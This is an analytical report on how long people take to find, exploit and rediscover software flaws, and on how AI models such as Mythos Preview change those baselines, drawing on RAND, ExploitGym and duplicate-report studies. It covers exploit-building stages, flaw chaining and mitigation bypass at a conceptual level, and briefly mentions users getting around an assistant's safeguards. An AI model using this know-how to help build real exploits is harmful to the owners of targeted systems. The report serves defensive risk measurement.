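# How long it takes to find and exploit new software flaws, and what AI changes

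## The steps from an unknown flaw to a working exploit

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to break those rules, for example by running the attacker's program on another person's computer. Criminals, intelligence agencies and firms that test their clients' defences all use exploits, and until recently skilled people wrote nearly all of them. AI systems can now do a good part of this work. Whether that makes attackers much more dangerous depends on how hard the work was before, and measuring that requires breaking the work into steps.

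### One flaw, from crash to patch

The programmers of a photo viewer might set aside room for captions of 200 characters and forget to check the length. Ordinary captions fit, so nobody notices the mistake for years. Then someone opens a picture with a caption of 5,000 characters, the excess spills into memory that the program was using for something else, and the viewer crashes. The missing check is the vulnerability. The picture is a trigger input, which sets off the vulnerability but doesn't yet give anybody anything useful. An exploit would be a picture carefully designed so that the viewer runs a program of the sender's choosing instead of crashing.

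Many crashes never lead to a working exploit, partly because modern systems have mitigations, general defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. One common mitigation shuffles the layout of a program's memory each time the program starts, so someone who overflows the caption cannot tell what they are overwriting. A patch removes the flaw itself, in this case by adding the missing check, and the makers release it in a new version. Disclosure means telling people about the flaw, usually the makers privately first and the public later.

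Until the makers publicly release a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, named for the number of days they have known about it. Once the flaw is public, and usually patched, it becomes an n-day on every machine that still runs the old viewer. The use of "zero-day" varies a little. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), mostly uses it for any vulnerability without a public fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report by the AI company Anthropic on one of its own models (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reserves it for bugs that nobody knew about, which excludes flaws that the makers know of but have not yet fixed. "Proof of concept" is more ambiguous. It can mean an input that only triggers the flaw or a demonstration that an attacker's code runs, and getting from the first to the second may take a great deal of work.

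### The stages

A researcher chooses a target by judging where a search is likely to find a flaw worth exploiting. According to Ablon and Bogart, the odds depend on how many people have already examined the code, how complicated it is and how quickly it changes. Browsers change constantly, so they acquire new bugs faster than network routers do. This stage ends when the researcher has settled on a piece of software and has a copy to test.

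People search for flaws by reading the code or by running fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The search ends when they have a suspected flaw, preferably with an input that triggers it, but it may never end, because a month without results does not show that there was nothing to find. This makes it hard to say how long the stage takes.

The next step is diagnosis, which establishes whether the flaw matters. The researcher traces the crash to its cause, learns to reproduce it on demand, and works out whether an outsider could reach the faulty code and what they would gain. Most crashes fail this test. Developers gave Ablon and Bogart estimates of the useful share ranging from 0.5–1 percent to 50 percent, and the highest came from someone whose search method avoided most of the useless crashes. Low-cost AI detection adds to the work of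 diagnosis because models can mistake safe code for flawed code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an article from the security company AISLE, Fort gave six models the repaired version of a faulty function three times each, and only one model recognised every time that the code was safe. Diagnosis is complete when someone can trigger the flaw at will and explain why it is serious. Bug hunters who report flaws to the software's makers, for money or credit, often stop at this point.

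Building the exploit is closer to engineering under tight constraints. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, describe a significant gap between a crash and a working exploit. They also note that constructing an exploit is difficult, while checking whether it succeeds is typically easy and unambiguous. The check still needs a definition of success. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks made from real vulnerabilities, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) place a secret string where only code running with forbidden privileges can read it. An AI system passes if it retrieves the string and a second AI system, acting as judge, confirms that it used the vulnerability in the task rather than an easier one nearby. Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Anthropic's report, retrieved the string in 226 tasks, and the judge confirmed that it had used the intended vulnerability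 in 157 of them. Any of the 226 exploits would serve an attacker, but only the 157 show how hard a particular flaw is to exploit.

An exploit that works once on its author's machine may fail on the next one. Making it reliable takes testing and repair, and some developers try the exploit about 1,000 times on each combination of software version and configuration. The reliability required depends on the customer. One may care about a single version of the photo viewer, and another about every version in use. Often a single flaw is not enough. In the photo viewer, the long caption lets an attacker overwrite memory, but the shuffled layout hides where things are stored, so the developer may need another flaw that leaks the layout. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities into one exploit for the Linux kernel,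 the core of a widely used operating system. Each time developers need another flaw, they have to go back to searching.

Delivery means getting the exploit to a real target, which here requires getting the right person to open the picture. Different people often do this work, on machines whose settings and workload the exploit's developer never saw. Ablon and Bogart mention one exploit that kept working in the lab but not outside it. Delivery ends when the exploit has run on the target. Separate software, called an implant, handles anything after that, such as staying on the machine or copying files.

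An exploit needs maintenance for as long as it is in use. Every new release of the photo viewer may break the exploit, so the developer has to test it again each time. An exploit that combines three flaws stops working when the viewer's makers patch any one of them. A rewrite of the software can also make a previously useless flaw exploitable, so some researchers keep records of flaws they failed to exploit.

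### Three clocks

"How long does it take?" can refer to any of three durations. The developer's working time is the time spent finding the flaw and building the exploit. The life of a secret flaw runs from its private discovery until someone else discovers and discloses it. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from public disclosure to the first known attack. The table gives an invented history for the photo viewer.

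| Day | Event | Developer's working time | Life of the secret flaw | Time-to-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | A researcher begins searching the viewer | starts | | |
| 0 | The researcher finds the caption flaw and judges it worth exploiting | runs | starts | |
| 5 | Another job comes up | pauses | runs | |
| 25 | The researcher returns to the viewer | resumes | runs | |
| 30 | The exploit works reliably | stops at 70 days | runs | |
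| 400 | A stranger finds the same flaw and tells the makers | | runs | |
| 460 | The makers publish the flaw and a patch | | stops at 460 days | starts |
| 467 | First known attack on unpatched viewers | | | stops at 7 days |

Real records rarely capture working time directly. Ablon and Bogart had data on 207 exploits from an anonymous group of professional developers, with up to three dates for each. The "birth" date is when a developer found a vulnerability and decided it deserved a full exploit, the "mature" date is when the first reliable exploit was ready, and the "death" date is when an outsider publicly disclosed the vulnerability. The time from birth to death is the secret flaw's lifespan. The time from birth to maturity is the development time, which had a median of 22 days in the study and only approximates working time. In the invented history, it would be 30 days, which leaves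 out 60 days of searching and includes 20 days when nobody was working on the exploit. Leaving out the search matters because the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that finding a vulnerability generally takes longer than exploiting it.

Time-to-exploit can be negative. Suppose a client of the researcher had used the exploit on day 100 and investigators later found the traces. The first known attack would then precede disclosure by 360 days, even though no one had developed an exploit any faster. If the investigators had missed the traces, time-to-exploit would have stayed at seven days.

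Faster exploit-building shortens working time by definition. Its effect on the other two clocks, the time from disclosure to exploitation and the life of a secret flaw, is an open question. For n-days the link looks close, because the patch points to the flaw and removes most of the search. Carlini and colleagues write that the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit is the only thing between disclosure and mass exploitation. This is a little too strong, because the attacker must also choose and reach victims, but building time is at least one of the delays. The life of a secret flaw depends instead on how many other people are looking in the same place and whether they publish what they find.

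### Baseline and uplift

A baseline is the time, cost or success rate to expect without the AI system being assessed. Uplift is the improvement over that baseline that access to the system gives. Sources differ on what "without" means. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses as its baseline an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. Under one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uplift is instead what a model adds beyond other publicly available research or tools. Those tools now include earlier AI models, so a new model might give large uplift over an attacker from 2016 and hardly any over an attacker who has last year's model. The 2016 comparison shows what AI as a whole has changed, but a company deciding whether to release one more model needs the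 comparison with last year's model.

Uplift also comes in at least four kinds: the work may go faster, cost less, succeed more often, or become possible for people who could not do it at all. Some notation helps to distinguish most of these. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through a biological case, starts from the probability that an attempt succeeds after a person has spent time t on it. Here p₀(t) is that probability without the AI assistant, and p₁(t) is the probability with it. The difference p₁(t) − p₀(t) is the uplift in success rate at a fixed effort, and averaging it over how long people actually spend gives the overall change per attempt. The paper's model also counts the time users lose in getting around the assistant's safeguards, which can offset the gain.

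The same two curves also show how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose that a competent developer working alone has a 20 percent chance of producing a working exploit after 40 hours, and that with AI the chance is 20 percent after five hours and 60 percent after 40. AI then triples the chance of success at 40 hours and makes reaching a 20 percent chance eight times faster. A headline could report either figure for the same developer and AI system. Calculating the change in cost also requires the prices of labour and computing, and running many copies of a model at once can make the work faster but more expensive.

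For a novice, p₀(t) may be close to zero however large t gets. In that case there is no baseline time for calculating a speed ratio, and the uplift is that more people can do the work. Ciocarlie and colleagues likewise list scarce expertise and excessive human effort as separate obstacles. Anthropic's report has an example of each kind of uplift. Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. This is uplift in speed, though the comparison is with an estimate rather than a timed person. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one in the morning, which is uplift in who can do the work. Neither example comes from an uplift study in the strict sense, which is a controlled trial comparing a group with access to the model and a group without.

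Murray and colleagues divide uplift by its effect on attacks: efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). These effects come after exploit development. Cheaper exploits may increase volume, or they may have no effect if delivery was already the bottleneck.

### What "AI found it in an hour" leaves out

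A claim about the time or cost of finding or exploiting a flaw is unclear unless it states the stage reached, the starting information and the number of attempts. One of Mythos Preview's best-known finds is a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The flaw lets an outsider crash a machine but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of the successful run at under $50, but add that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. That total overstates the cost of this one flaw, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings, at an average of a few hundred dollars each.

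Repeated attempts also make elapsed time misleading. If each one-hour run has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw, 1,000 independent runs have about a 63 percent chance of finding it. Running them all in parallel takes one hour of elapsed time but 1,000 hours of machine time, plus whatever time people spend sorting the reports.

Whether a model finds a flaw can depend on what it is given at the start. Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the single function containing another flaw that Mythos Preview had found, in the operating system FreeBSD, with notes on where the function's input came from. All eight spotted the flaw. The security company Semgrep then tried giving models more of the code. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, no model found the flaw when given the whole file, and none found it reliably even when given the right function. Models found it reliably only when given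 a precise description of it. Semgrep counts Fort's test as one that supplied such a description, while Fort describes the notes as architectural context. Fort's company and Semgrep both sell security tools, so both have an interest in how impressive the models look. Fort also says that the test was not end-to-end discovery, which is not disputed.

The *ExploitGym* result shows which details a claim must include to be usable. Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 of 898 tasks, with one attempt of at most two hours at each and mitigations switched off. Wang and colleagues gave the model the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggered it, but withheld the patch. Someone had already found each flaw before the timer started, so the result measures exploit-building and cannot be compared with a human figure that includes the search.

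## Setting a baseline for how long people take

Ablon and Bogart's figure for how long people take to build an exploit excludes the time spent finding the flaw. It comes from the records of the anonymous developers described above, a group they call BUSBY. The records run from 2002 to 2016, before AI models could write exploits. Ablon and Bogart knew of no earlier public research that used real data on current zero-days, so this baseline depends heavily on one group.

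### The RAND measurement

The median of 22 days comes from the 159 exploits, out of 207, that had dates for both the start and the end of development. Of the 159, 50 took a week or less, 113 (71 percent) took no more than 31 days, and 16 took over 90. Development times ranged from one day to 955 days, or more than two and a half years. The 955-day exploit and another that took about two years both attacked Windows remotely, and Ablon and Bogart attribute both delays to trouble making the exploit reliable.

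The dataset covers 23 developers. Some had worked for governments, and Ablon and Bogart judge the group to be about as skilled as a state's own team. Output was very uneven. Three people account for 92 of the exploits, and one of those three worked only on Linux. Specialists like that keep pieces of earlier exploits to reuse, which may be one reason the times are so short. Someone equally able but new to the platform would have to build those pieces first, and the 22 days include little of that work.

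The measured time also excludes the search for the flaw and much of the diagnosis. For some exploits, the only early date on record was that of a rough proof of concept, so the measured time leaves out part of the building as well. Other records can make the time too long. Where Ablon and Bogart knew only the month of discovery, they used the first day of that month, which can add up to 30 days to an exploit's time, a large error when the median is 22 days. The measured time ends when the exploit is ready for a client and doesn't include later work to support more versions of the target.

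### Hours, mitigations and old targets

Twenty-two calendar days is about 16 working days, or roughly 126 hours at eight hours a day. This assumes that one person worked on the exploit full time, but the records don't show whether this was the case. Developers sometimes put a difficult flaw aside for months, until a client asked for it or a change in the software removed an obstacle, and sometimes they passed it to a colleague. An evaluator who compares 126 hours with an AI system's running time should therefore state that the figure was converted from calendar days, since nobody timed the work.

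Mitigations should make exploits slower to build, and the records allow a partial test of this. Programs keep much of their working data in two areas of memory, the stack and the heap. The stack is orderly and fairly predictable, while the heap is a pool that the program draws on as it runs, which makes it harder to manipulate. Before 2007, exploits for stack overflows were more common. Security vendors concentrated their defences on the stack, and exploit developers moved to the less protected heap. By 2010 the heap had more protections too, and the difference evened out. Ablon and Bogart report that the time BUSBY needed to develop an exploit for this class of flaw did not change over this period.

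Mitigations may slow attackers even if the average time to develop an exploit stays the same, because the developers chose which flaws to exploit. When stack flaws became harder to exploit, they could drop the hardest ones and work on heap flaws instead. Their finished exploits would then take about as long as before, even if a typical stack flaw now took far longer. An attacker who has to get into one particular system does not have that choice. Mitigations can also move work to another stage. Getting past a defence in a browser or an operating system may require another flaw, and Ablon and Bogart treat the time spent finding it as extra search time. The 22 days include that time only if the developer starts looking for the extra flaw after deciding to exploit the original one.

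The targets are also old. The dataset lists 93 exploits that work on Windows, 56 on Linux and 18 on Mac OS X, but only three on Android, and it has no category for iPhones. Only seven of the 207 escape from a virtual machine or a sandbox (a restricted area where a program such as a browser runs code it does not trust), a step that attacks on modern browsers usually need. Another 20 to 30 exploits, and some of the group's work from 2014 to 2016, are missing because they were too sensitive to share. The figure of 22 days is probably too low for a fully updated phone or browser today, but these data don't show by how much.

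### One median, many kinds of flaw

The median of 22 days may be a poor guide to how long a particular kind of flaw takes to exploit, since one flaw in the set took a day and another took 955. Ablon and Bogart checked whether development time varied with the type of flaw, the platform, whether the source code was open or closed, or the class of exploit, and found no pattern. This is only weak evidence that the types are alike, because 159 exploits spread over dozens of types would reveal only a very large difference. The study therefore can't provide a separate figure for, say, Linux flaws that depend on precise timing.

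The full distribution is more useful than its median. It can be read as a rough version of the curve p₀(t) from the previous section, the chance of success by time t without AI, with calendar time in place of effort. But it first needs a correction for unfinished exploits, because 29 of the 207 entries (about 14 percent) never got beyond a proof of concept. In roughly half of these, the exploit needed a capability or condition that was not available, and in the rest the group already had enough exploits for that software. The right-hand column below adds all 29 to the 159 finished exploits and counts them as failures.

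| Deadline | Finished, out of 159 completed exploits | Finished, out of 188 including the unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 31% | 27% |
| 31 days | 71% | 60% |
| 90 days | 90% | 76% |

For BUSBY's developers, the chance of success on a flaw they had decided to exploit probably lies between the two columns, because some flaws may have gone unexploited for lack of need rather than lack of skill. The median time changes little, staying between 20 and 30 days even if all 29 flaws are counted as failures. Neither column includes the flaws that developers rejected at the outset as not worth a full exploit.

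A single report that an AI system built a working exploit in a day is poor evidence that AI beats a professional when the flaw's difficulty is unknown. A BUSBY developer also built one in a day, and almost a third of the group's exploits took a week or less. A model that needed a day for each of 30 flaws, picked without regard to how easy they looked, would be far outside the human distribution.

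Ablon and Bogart give no mean, but their histogram implies one of about 40 days or more, nearly double the median. The 12 slowest exploits, which took over 120 days each, account for roughly half of all development days in the dataset. A model that exploited the easy flaws in an hour but failed on the hard ones could greatly reduce the median without reducing the time spent on those 12.

### How long the search took

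BUSBY's records do not cover the search for flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals with experience of exploit development how long it takes. One company said its searches averaged about a month and very rarely took more than two. Another estimated two to three weeks. Searches of an operating system's kernel often took at least three to four weeks. Ablon and Bogart used these answers to settle on a range of two weeks to three months, with an average of around a month.

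These figures probably make flaws look easier to find than they are, because they leave out abandoned searches. A researcher typically spends between a week and a month on a product, then drops it or hands it to a colleague. After two or three such rounds, which take three months at most in total, researchers set the product aside. The average therefore excludes any search that would have succeeded in its sixth month. Some clients do pay for half a year's work on one platform, however, and one in-house group had been examining the same product for 18 months.

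How long it takes to find a flaw also depends on the method. Preparing a fuzzer can take longer than running it. One interviewee said that a fuzzer, once set up, could find flaws in seconds, though mostly shallow ones. Reading code by hand takes days, weeks or months but finds deeper flaws.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines will find the same flaws in half the time, but that each additional flaw found within the same time multiplies the number of machines required.

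Their model explains why. It treats a fuzzer as drawing inputs at random, with a probability pᵢ that any one input triggers flaw i. The expected number of flaws found after n inputs is then

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest flaw in a program, one in 10,000 triggers the next, one in 100,000 the one after, and so on. Testing 1,000 inputs will probably find the easiest flaw and miss the rest. Testing 10,000 will probably find two, and each further flaw takes ten times as many inputs as the one before. But ten machines can find the same two flaws in a tenth of the time by splitting the 10,000 inputs between them.

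The experiments fit this picture closely, though they involved some simplification. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the timestamps of real runs, and they assumed that machines share work with no loss, so a real search would need more computing power. Their direct counts of vulnerabilities come from only 25 test programs, each with a known vulnerability. The result also applies only to a given fuzzer with fixed settings. A better tool, or a person who reads the code, has a different chance of reaching each flaw and may quickly find one that the fuzzer would almost never hit. Still, it follows that search time depends on how much others have already searched the software and with what tools, so a baseline for discovery needs a date and some account of the target's history.

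### Who is searching, and where

An attacker who will accept a flaw in any of a thousand programs has a much easier job than one who needs a flaw in a particular program. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, measured the difference in a November 2019 experiment. Twelve volunteers from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, worked in two teams of six. Eight of the 15 applicants had less than a year's hacking experience. The teams looked for flaws in a four-year-old release of OpenWrt, an operating system for home routers. Each team spent four working days on two fixed programs and another four on programs it chose from about 1,000, with instructions to give up quickly on difficult ones. One team started with the fixed programs and the other with the free choice.

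The volunteers wrote harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs to the target, and Nosco and colleagues later ran each harness for 24 hours in three separate trials. A team's harnesses found between two and four distinct bugs per trial when the team had two fixed targets, and between 23 and 49 when it could choose its targets freely. Six people working for four days is 24 person-days, which gives 6 to 12 person-days per bug on the fixed targets and about half a day to one day per bug with free choice. These bugs are crashes in old software, and nobody established how many an attacker could exploit. It may be few, so the figures can't be compared with RAND's figure of a month per exploitable flaw. The comparison between the two ways of working is more reliable, and it shows that the same people found about ten times as many bugs when they could abandon a hard target.

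Published accounts with dates are scarce for well-defended targets. Nosco and colleagues cite a project by Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, which found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over one year with custom-built tools. That averages one bug every two weeks, but the effort per bug can't be calculated without the number of people and the hours they worked. The figure also excludes the time needed to turn bugs into working exploits.

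Years of experience don't fully capture a person's skill. Daniel Votipka, then a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, worked on a study that interviewed 25 software testers and hackers about how they find vulnerabilities. According to his summary for the Swiss Cyber Storm conference, the two groups work in similar ways but get different results, mostly because the breadth of their experience differs. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021), which describes the same research, adds that overall results improve when the people involved have varied experience. A baseline built from one specialist may therefore misjudge a mixed team. For *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), Happe and Cito interviewed twelve security professionals about how they think and what problems they run into. Interviews about process help explain why the ranges are so wide, but they don't measure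 how long the work takes.

Votipka (2020) wrote in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* that finding vulnerabilities still generally required human intelligence and would for the foreseeable future. The forecast has not held up well, but the description of 2020 supports treating these figures as human baselines, even though people used automated fuzzers throughout.

### A baseline by stage

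Ablon and Bogart add a month of searching to 22 days of development and get about 37 working days per exploit. They warn that this leaves out failed attempts. As a rough check, each researcher on another team they spoke to shipped about four working exploits a year, which is about 65 days per exploit in a year of 261 working days. The extra 28 days would have to cover fruitless searches, flaws that no client wanted, maintenance and holidays. That seems plausible, although the two figures come from different groups. The 65-day figure is the better starting point for estimating how many exploits a team of a given size can produce, because it includes the failures.

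In the table, "measured" ranges come from dated records or an experiment, and "estimated" ranges come from interviews or from arithmetic based on them. "Empty" means that none of the studies above gives a usable figure. Some of the most important cells for judging AI are empty, including those for a novice building any exploit at all and a professional attacking a current phone. An evaluator who needs one of these figures can time people on a comparable task or make an explicit guess, but should not use the 22-day figure instead.

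| Stage | Target | Skill | Time without AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Any of about 1,000 old router programs | Mixed team, many novices | 0.5–1 person-day per distinct bug, exploitable or not | Measured |
| Search | Two fixed router programs | Mixed team, many novices | 6–12 person-days per distinct bug, exploitable or not | Measured |
| Search | Varied commercial and open-source software, up to 2016 | Professional | 2 weeks to 3 months per exploitable flaw, average about 1 month; excludes abandoned searches | Estimated |
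| Search | Operating system kernel, up to 2016 | Professional | Often at least 3–4 weeks per exploitable flaw | Estimated |
| Search | Safari browser | Expert team | 26 bugs in 1 year | Count measured, effort empty |
| Search | Hardened target | Novice | – | Empty |
| Diagnosis | Any | Any | – | Empty |
| Exploit-building | Varied software, 2002–2016 | Professional | Median 22 calendar days; most between 6 and 37; full range 1–955 | Measured |
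| Exploit-building | Varied software, 2002–2016 | Professional | About 16 working days at the median | Estimated |
| Exploit-building | Current phone or browser | Professional | –, probably above 22 days | Empty |
| Exploit-building | Any | Novice | – | Empty |
| Support for further versions | Any | Any | – | Empty |
| Delivery | Any | Any | – | Empty |
| Search to reliable exploit | Varied software, up to 2016 | Professional | 37 working days without failures, about 65 with them | Estimated |

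## Estimating how long a flaw stays secret and how often others find it

BUSBY's records also show which of the group's flaws outsiders later disclosed, and when. These dates give a baseline for how long a flaw stays secret. Anyone judging an AI system needs that baseline because faster discovery gives attackers new flaws but also makes them lose old ones when other people find and report the same flaws.

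### Lifetimes that have not ended

Suppose a developer holds five secret flaws. Outsiders disclosed one after one year and another after three. The other three are still secret after two, four and six years. Averaging only the two disclosed flaws gives a lifetime of two years, which is too short because it ignores the flaws that lasted. Counting the other three as if they were disclosed today gives 3.2 years, which is still too short. Statisticians call those three records censored, meaning that each flaw's true lifetime is known only to exceed the time it has stayed secret so far.

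Survival analysis counts a censored record for as long as anyone watched it and then drops it. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies together the chances of getting past each death. In the example, five flaws were under observation when the first died, so 4/5 survived. By the third year one record had dropped out, leaving three, and one of those died, so 2/3 survived. The estimated chance of lasting beyond three years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 percent. In general, with dᵢ deaths among nᵢ flaws under observation at time tᵢ,

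S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all tᵢ up to t

A second tool is the hazard, the rate at which surviving flaws die. Two deaths in 16 flaw-years of observation give a hazard of 0.125 a year. If the hazard h is constant, the share of flaws surviving to time t is e^(−ht) and the mean life is 1/h, which is eight years in this example.

Ablon and Bogart applied both methods to 127 exploits with known discovery dates that were either still secret or disclosed by outsiders. An exploit counted as disclosed once an outsider disclosed any one of the flaws it needed. By March 2016, 63 had been disclosed and 64 were still secret. The Kaplan–Meier median time from discovery to disclosure was 5.07 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter of the exploits were disclosed within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53.

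The mean is less certain than the median because it depends on how long the longest-lived exploits last, and the records stop too soon to show that. Only one exploit was under observation after ten years. Ablon and Bogart therefore assumed a constant hazard, estimated it at 0.145 a year, and got a mean life of 6.90 years (95 percent interval 5.39 to 8.84). Their yearly counts give the same rate, with 63 deaths in roughly 434 years of observation across the 127 exploits.

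These lifetimes are probably somewhat too long. The 127 exploits exclude seven dead ones that had no discovery date because BUSBY had bought the flaws from other researchers. Those seven lasted less than a year and a half on average. An exploit also counts as dead only once its flaw is disclosed, so it stays "alive" in the data if a rival finds the flaw and keeps quiet. The 6.9 years therefore measures how long the flaws stayed unknown to the public, and others may have known about them for part of that time. The type of flaw, platform, access to source code and development time didn't predict how long an exploit lived, though with 63 deaths only a large effect would have been detectable.

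### Why the same data give 21, 13.5 and 5.7 percent a year

Ablon and Bogart also report a collision rate, the share of a private stock that others find and disclose in a stated period. For one year it is about 5.7 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a mean life of 6.9 years, because a constant hazard of 1/6.9 implies a loss of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5 percent, in any year. The gap is even larger in the yearly counts. Of the 127 exploits, 26 died in their first year, or 21 percent after allowing for the five that dropped out of observation.

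All three figures are correct, but they have different denominators. For the collision rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that reviews its stock once a year and discards any exploits that have died. They used a wider set of 192 exploits and published the percentage make-up of the stock at each of 14 yearly reviews. The last two rows below use counts worked out from those percentages.

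| What the deaths are divided by | Deaths disclosed by outsiders | Denominator | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exploits in their first year | 26 | about 124 exploits | 21% |
| Time under observation, constant hazard | 63 | about 434 exploit-years | 13.5% |
| Stock entries that were secret or died that year | 63 | about 610 entries | 10% |
| All stock entries | 63 | about 1,107 entries | 5.7% |

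The first drop, from 21 to 13.5 percent, comes from age. Exploits died at a rate of about 0.23 a year in their first year and 0.11 a year afterwards. Ablon and Bogart treat the rate as roughly constant because the uncertainty is wide, but they note that their fitted curve overestimates survival in the first two years. A falling rate is also to be expected if some flaws are easier to find than others, because outsiders find the easy ones early and mostly hard ones remain.

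The drop from 13.5 to 10 percent comes from how exploits are counted. A yearly review counts an exploit that arrived in November as a full entry, even though outsiders had only two months to find it.

The largest drop, from 10 to 5.7 percent, comes from including flaws that were very unlikely to become public. About 40 percent of the entries were flaws in products that their makers had abandoned, flaws that a rewrite had removed from the current version without anyone noticing them, or flaws whose status BUSBY hadn't settled. The survival analysis excludes all of these, but the collision rate counts them in its denominator, which lowers the rate.

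The published figure is 5.76 percent, which is the median of the 14 yearly percentages and counts as deaths eight exploits that BUSBY disclosed itself. Those two choices nearly cancel out. The median is a bigger problem over shorter periods. Ablon and Bogart give 0.87 percent for 90 days, but a quarter of the annual 5.7 percent is 1.4 percent. Their median for 30 days is zero, because most months had no deaths. About 40 percent of all 207 exploits had died by the end of the 14 years, so a collision rate given without its period can be used to support almost any position.

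The first-year figure of 21 percent is the most relevant for a professional who finds an exploitable flaw today, while the 5.7 percent figure is more useful to someone managing an old, mixed inventory of flaws.

### Counting duplicate reports

Software makers can see when two people report the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all rated high or critical in severity, from four open-source projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

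| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Two-thirds of the records are from Chrome, so the overall figure of 12.7 percent mostly reflects that one browser. The OpenSSL figure is based on poor records. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, the encryption library's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's own list credits only one.

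These numbers come from the October 2017 version. The July 2017 version had rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, and many of those labels did not mark a second discoverer. Some marked repeat reports from Google's automated fuzzing system, and others marked repeat reports from one person. For the revision, they checked the labelled duplicates by hand, kept only flaws in the stable release, and required reports from two different parties. A match between Google's fuzzers and an outsider still counts. Similar filtering lowered the Firefox rate from 17.1 to 14 percent. They also dropped a thought experiment that had applied their rates to the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its secret stock of flaws.

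Earlier counts were lower. Andy Ozment's 2005 paper counted flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that were credited to more than one finder. Herr and colleagues give his result as just under 8 percent in one place and 6.84 percent in another. Ozment warned that crediting two people does not prove they worked separately. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner's 2013 study of reward programmes for Chrome and Firefox found a mean of 4.6 percent for Chrome and anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox. Ablon and Bogart summarise the same study as 2.25 to 5 percent. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues much higher figures from its internal data: 16.9 percent for the most severe flaws and over 25 percent for the next two grades.

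According to Herr and colleagues, more than 60 percent of the repeats in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Two problems weaken this finding. The Android dates were recorded only by month, and just 20 of the 77 repeats fell in the same month as the original, so the 60 percent depends on including the following month. More importantly, people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is public, so a count of duplicate reports will almost never include late ones. The concentration in the first month therefore partly reflects how fast Google fixes flaws, as well as how fast other people find them.

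### Private stocks and public reports

Herr and colleagues thought RAND's rate was too low, especially its figure of under 1 percent for 90 days. Using the same denominator closes only part of the gap between the two estimates. In Chrome, a second party reported 6.9 percent of flaws within a month of the first report, while BUSBY lost about 2 percent of its exploits a month, even in their riskier first year.

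Selection could explain a gap of this size without any difference in the software. Imagine a program with 200 flaws. Of these, 50 are shallow, and any given bug hunter has a 60 percent chance of finding each one. The other 150 are deep, with a chance of 5 percent. One hunter will report about 37 flaws, 30 of them shallow. A second, independent hunter will find about 18 of those 37, so the rediscovery rate is 49 percent. A private developer who searches only the deep part of the code and keeps what turns up there will see the same hunter find 5 percent of the stock. If pᵢ is one searcher's chance of finding flaw i and qᵢ is the other's, the rediscovery rate is

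Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ pᵢ

It is high when both searchers are likely to find the same flaws and low when they are good at different things.

Professionals do seem to choose this way. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that private and public researchers look for different flaws with different methods, and one recommended auditing the most "annoying" code to stay ahead of the fuzzers. The two datasets also differ in who might rediscover a flaw, since in the Chrome data the second finder may be Google itself, which runs fuzzers on its own code continuously. BUSBY also contains only flaws worth a full exploit, while a bug tracker includes many that nobody could use.

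Neither rate shows whether a rival intelligence service holds the same flaw, which is what a government most wants to know. Ablon and Bogart point out that two private groups might overlap more than a private group and the public do, because they want similar things, or less, because each stops looking once it has a few flaws in a given target. The only public evidence comes from the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group that leaked NSA hacking tools. The leak contained five serious vulnerabilities, and someone else had already found one of them in use and had it patched. That is 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues advise scepticism because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock the five represent.

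### Many searchers with similar models

All the rates above come from searches by people who differed in training, tools and taste. Thousands of people now use the same few AI models to search the same code, so their searches may be much less independent.

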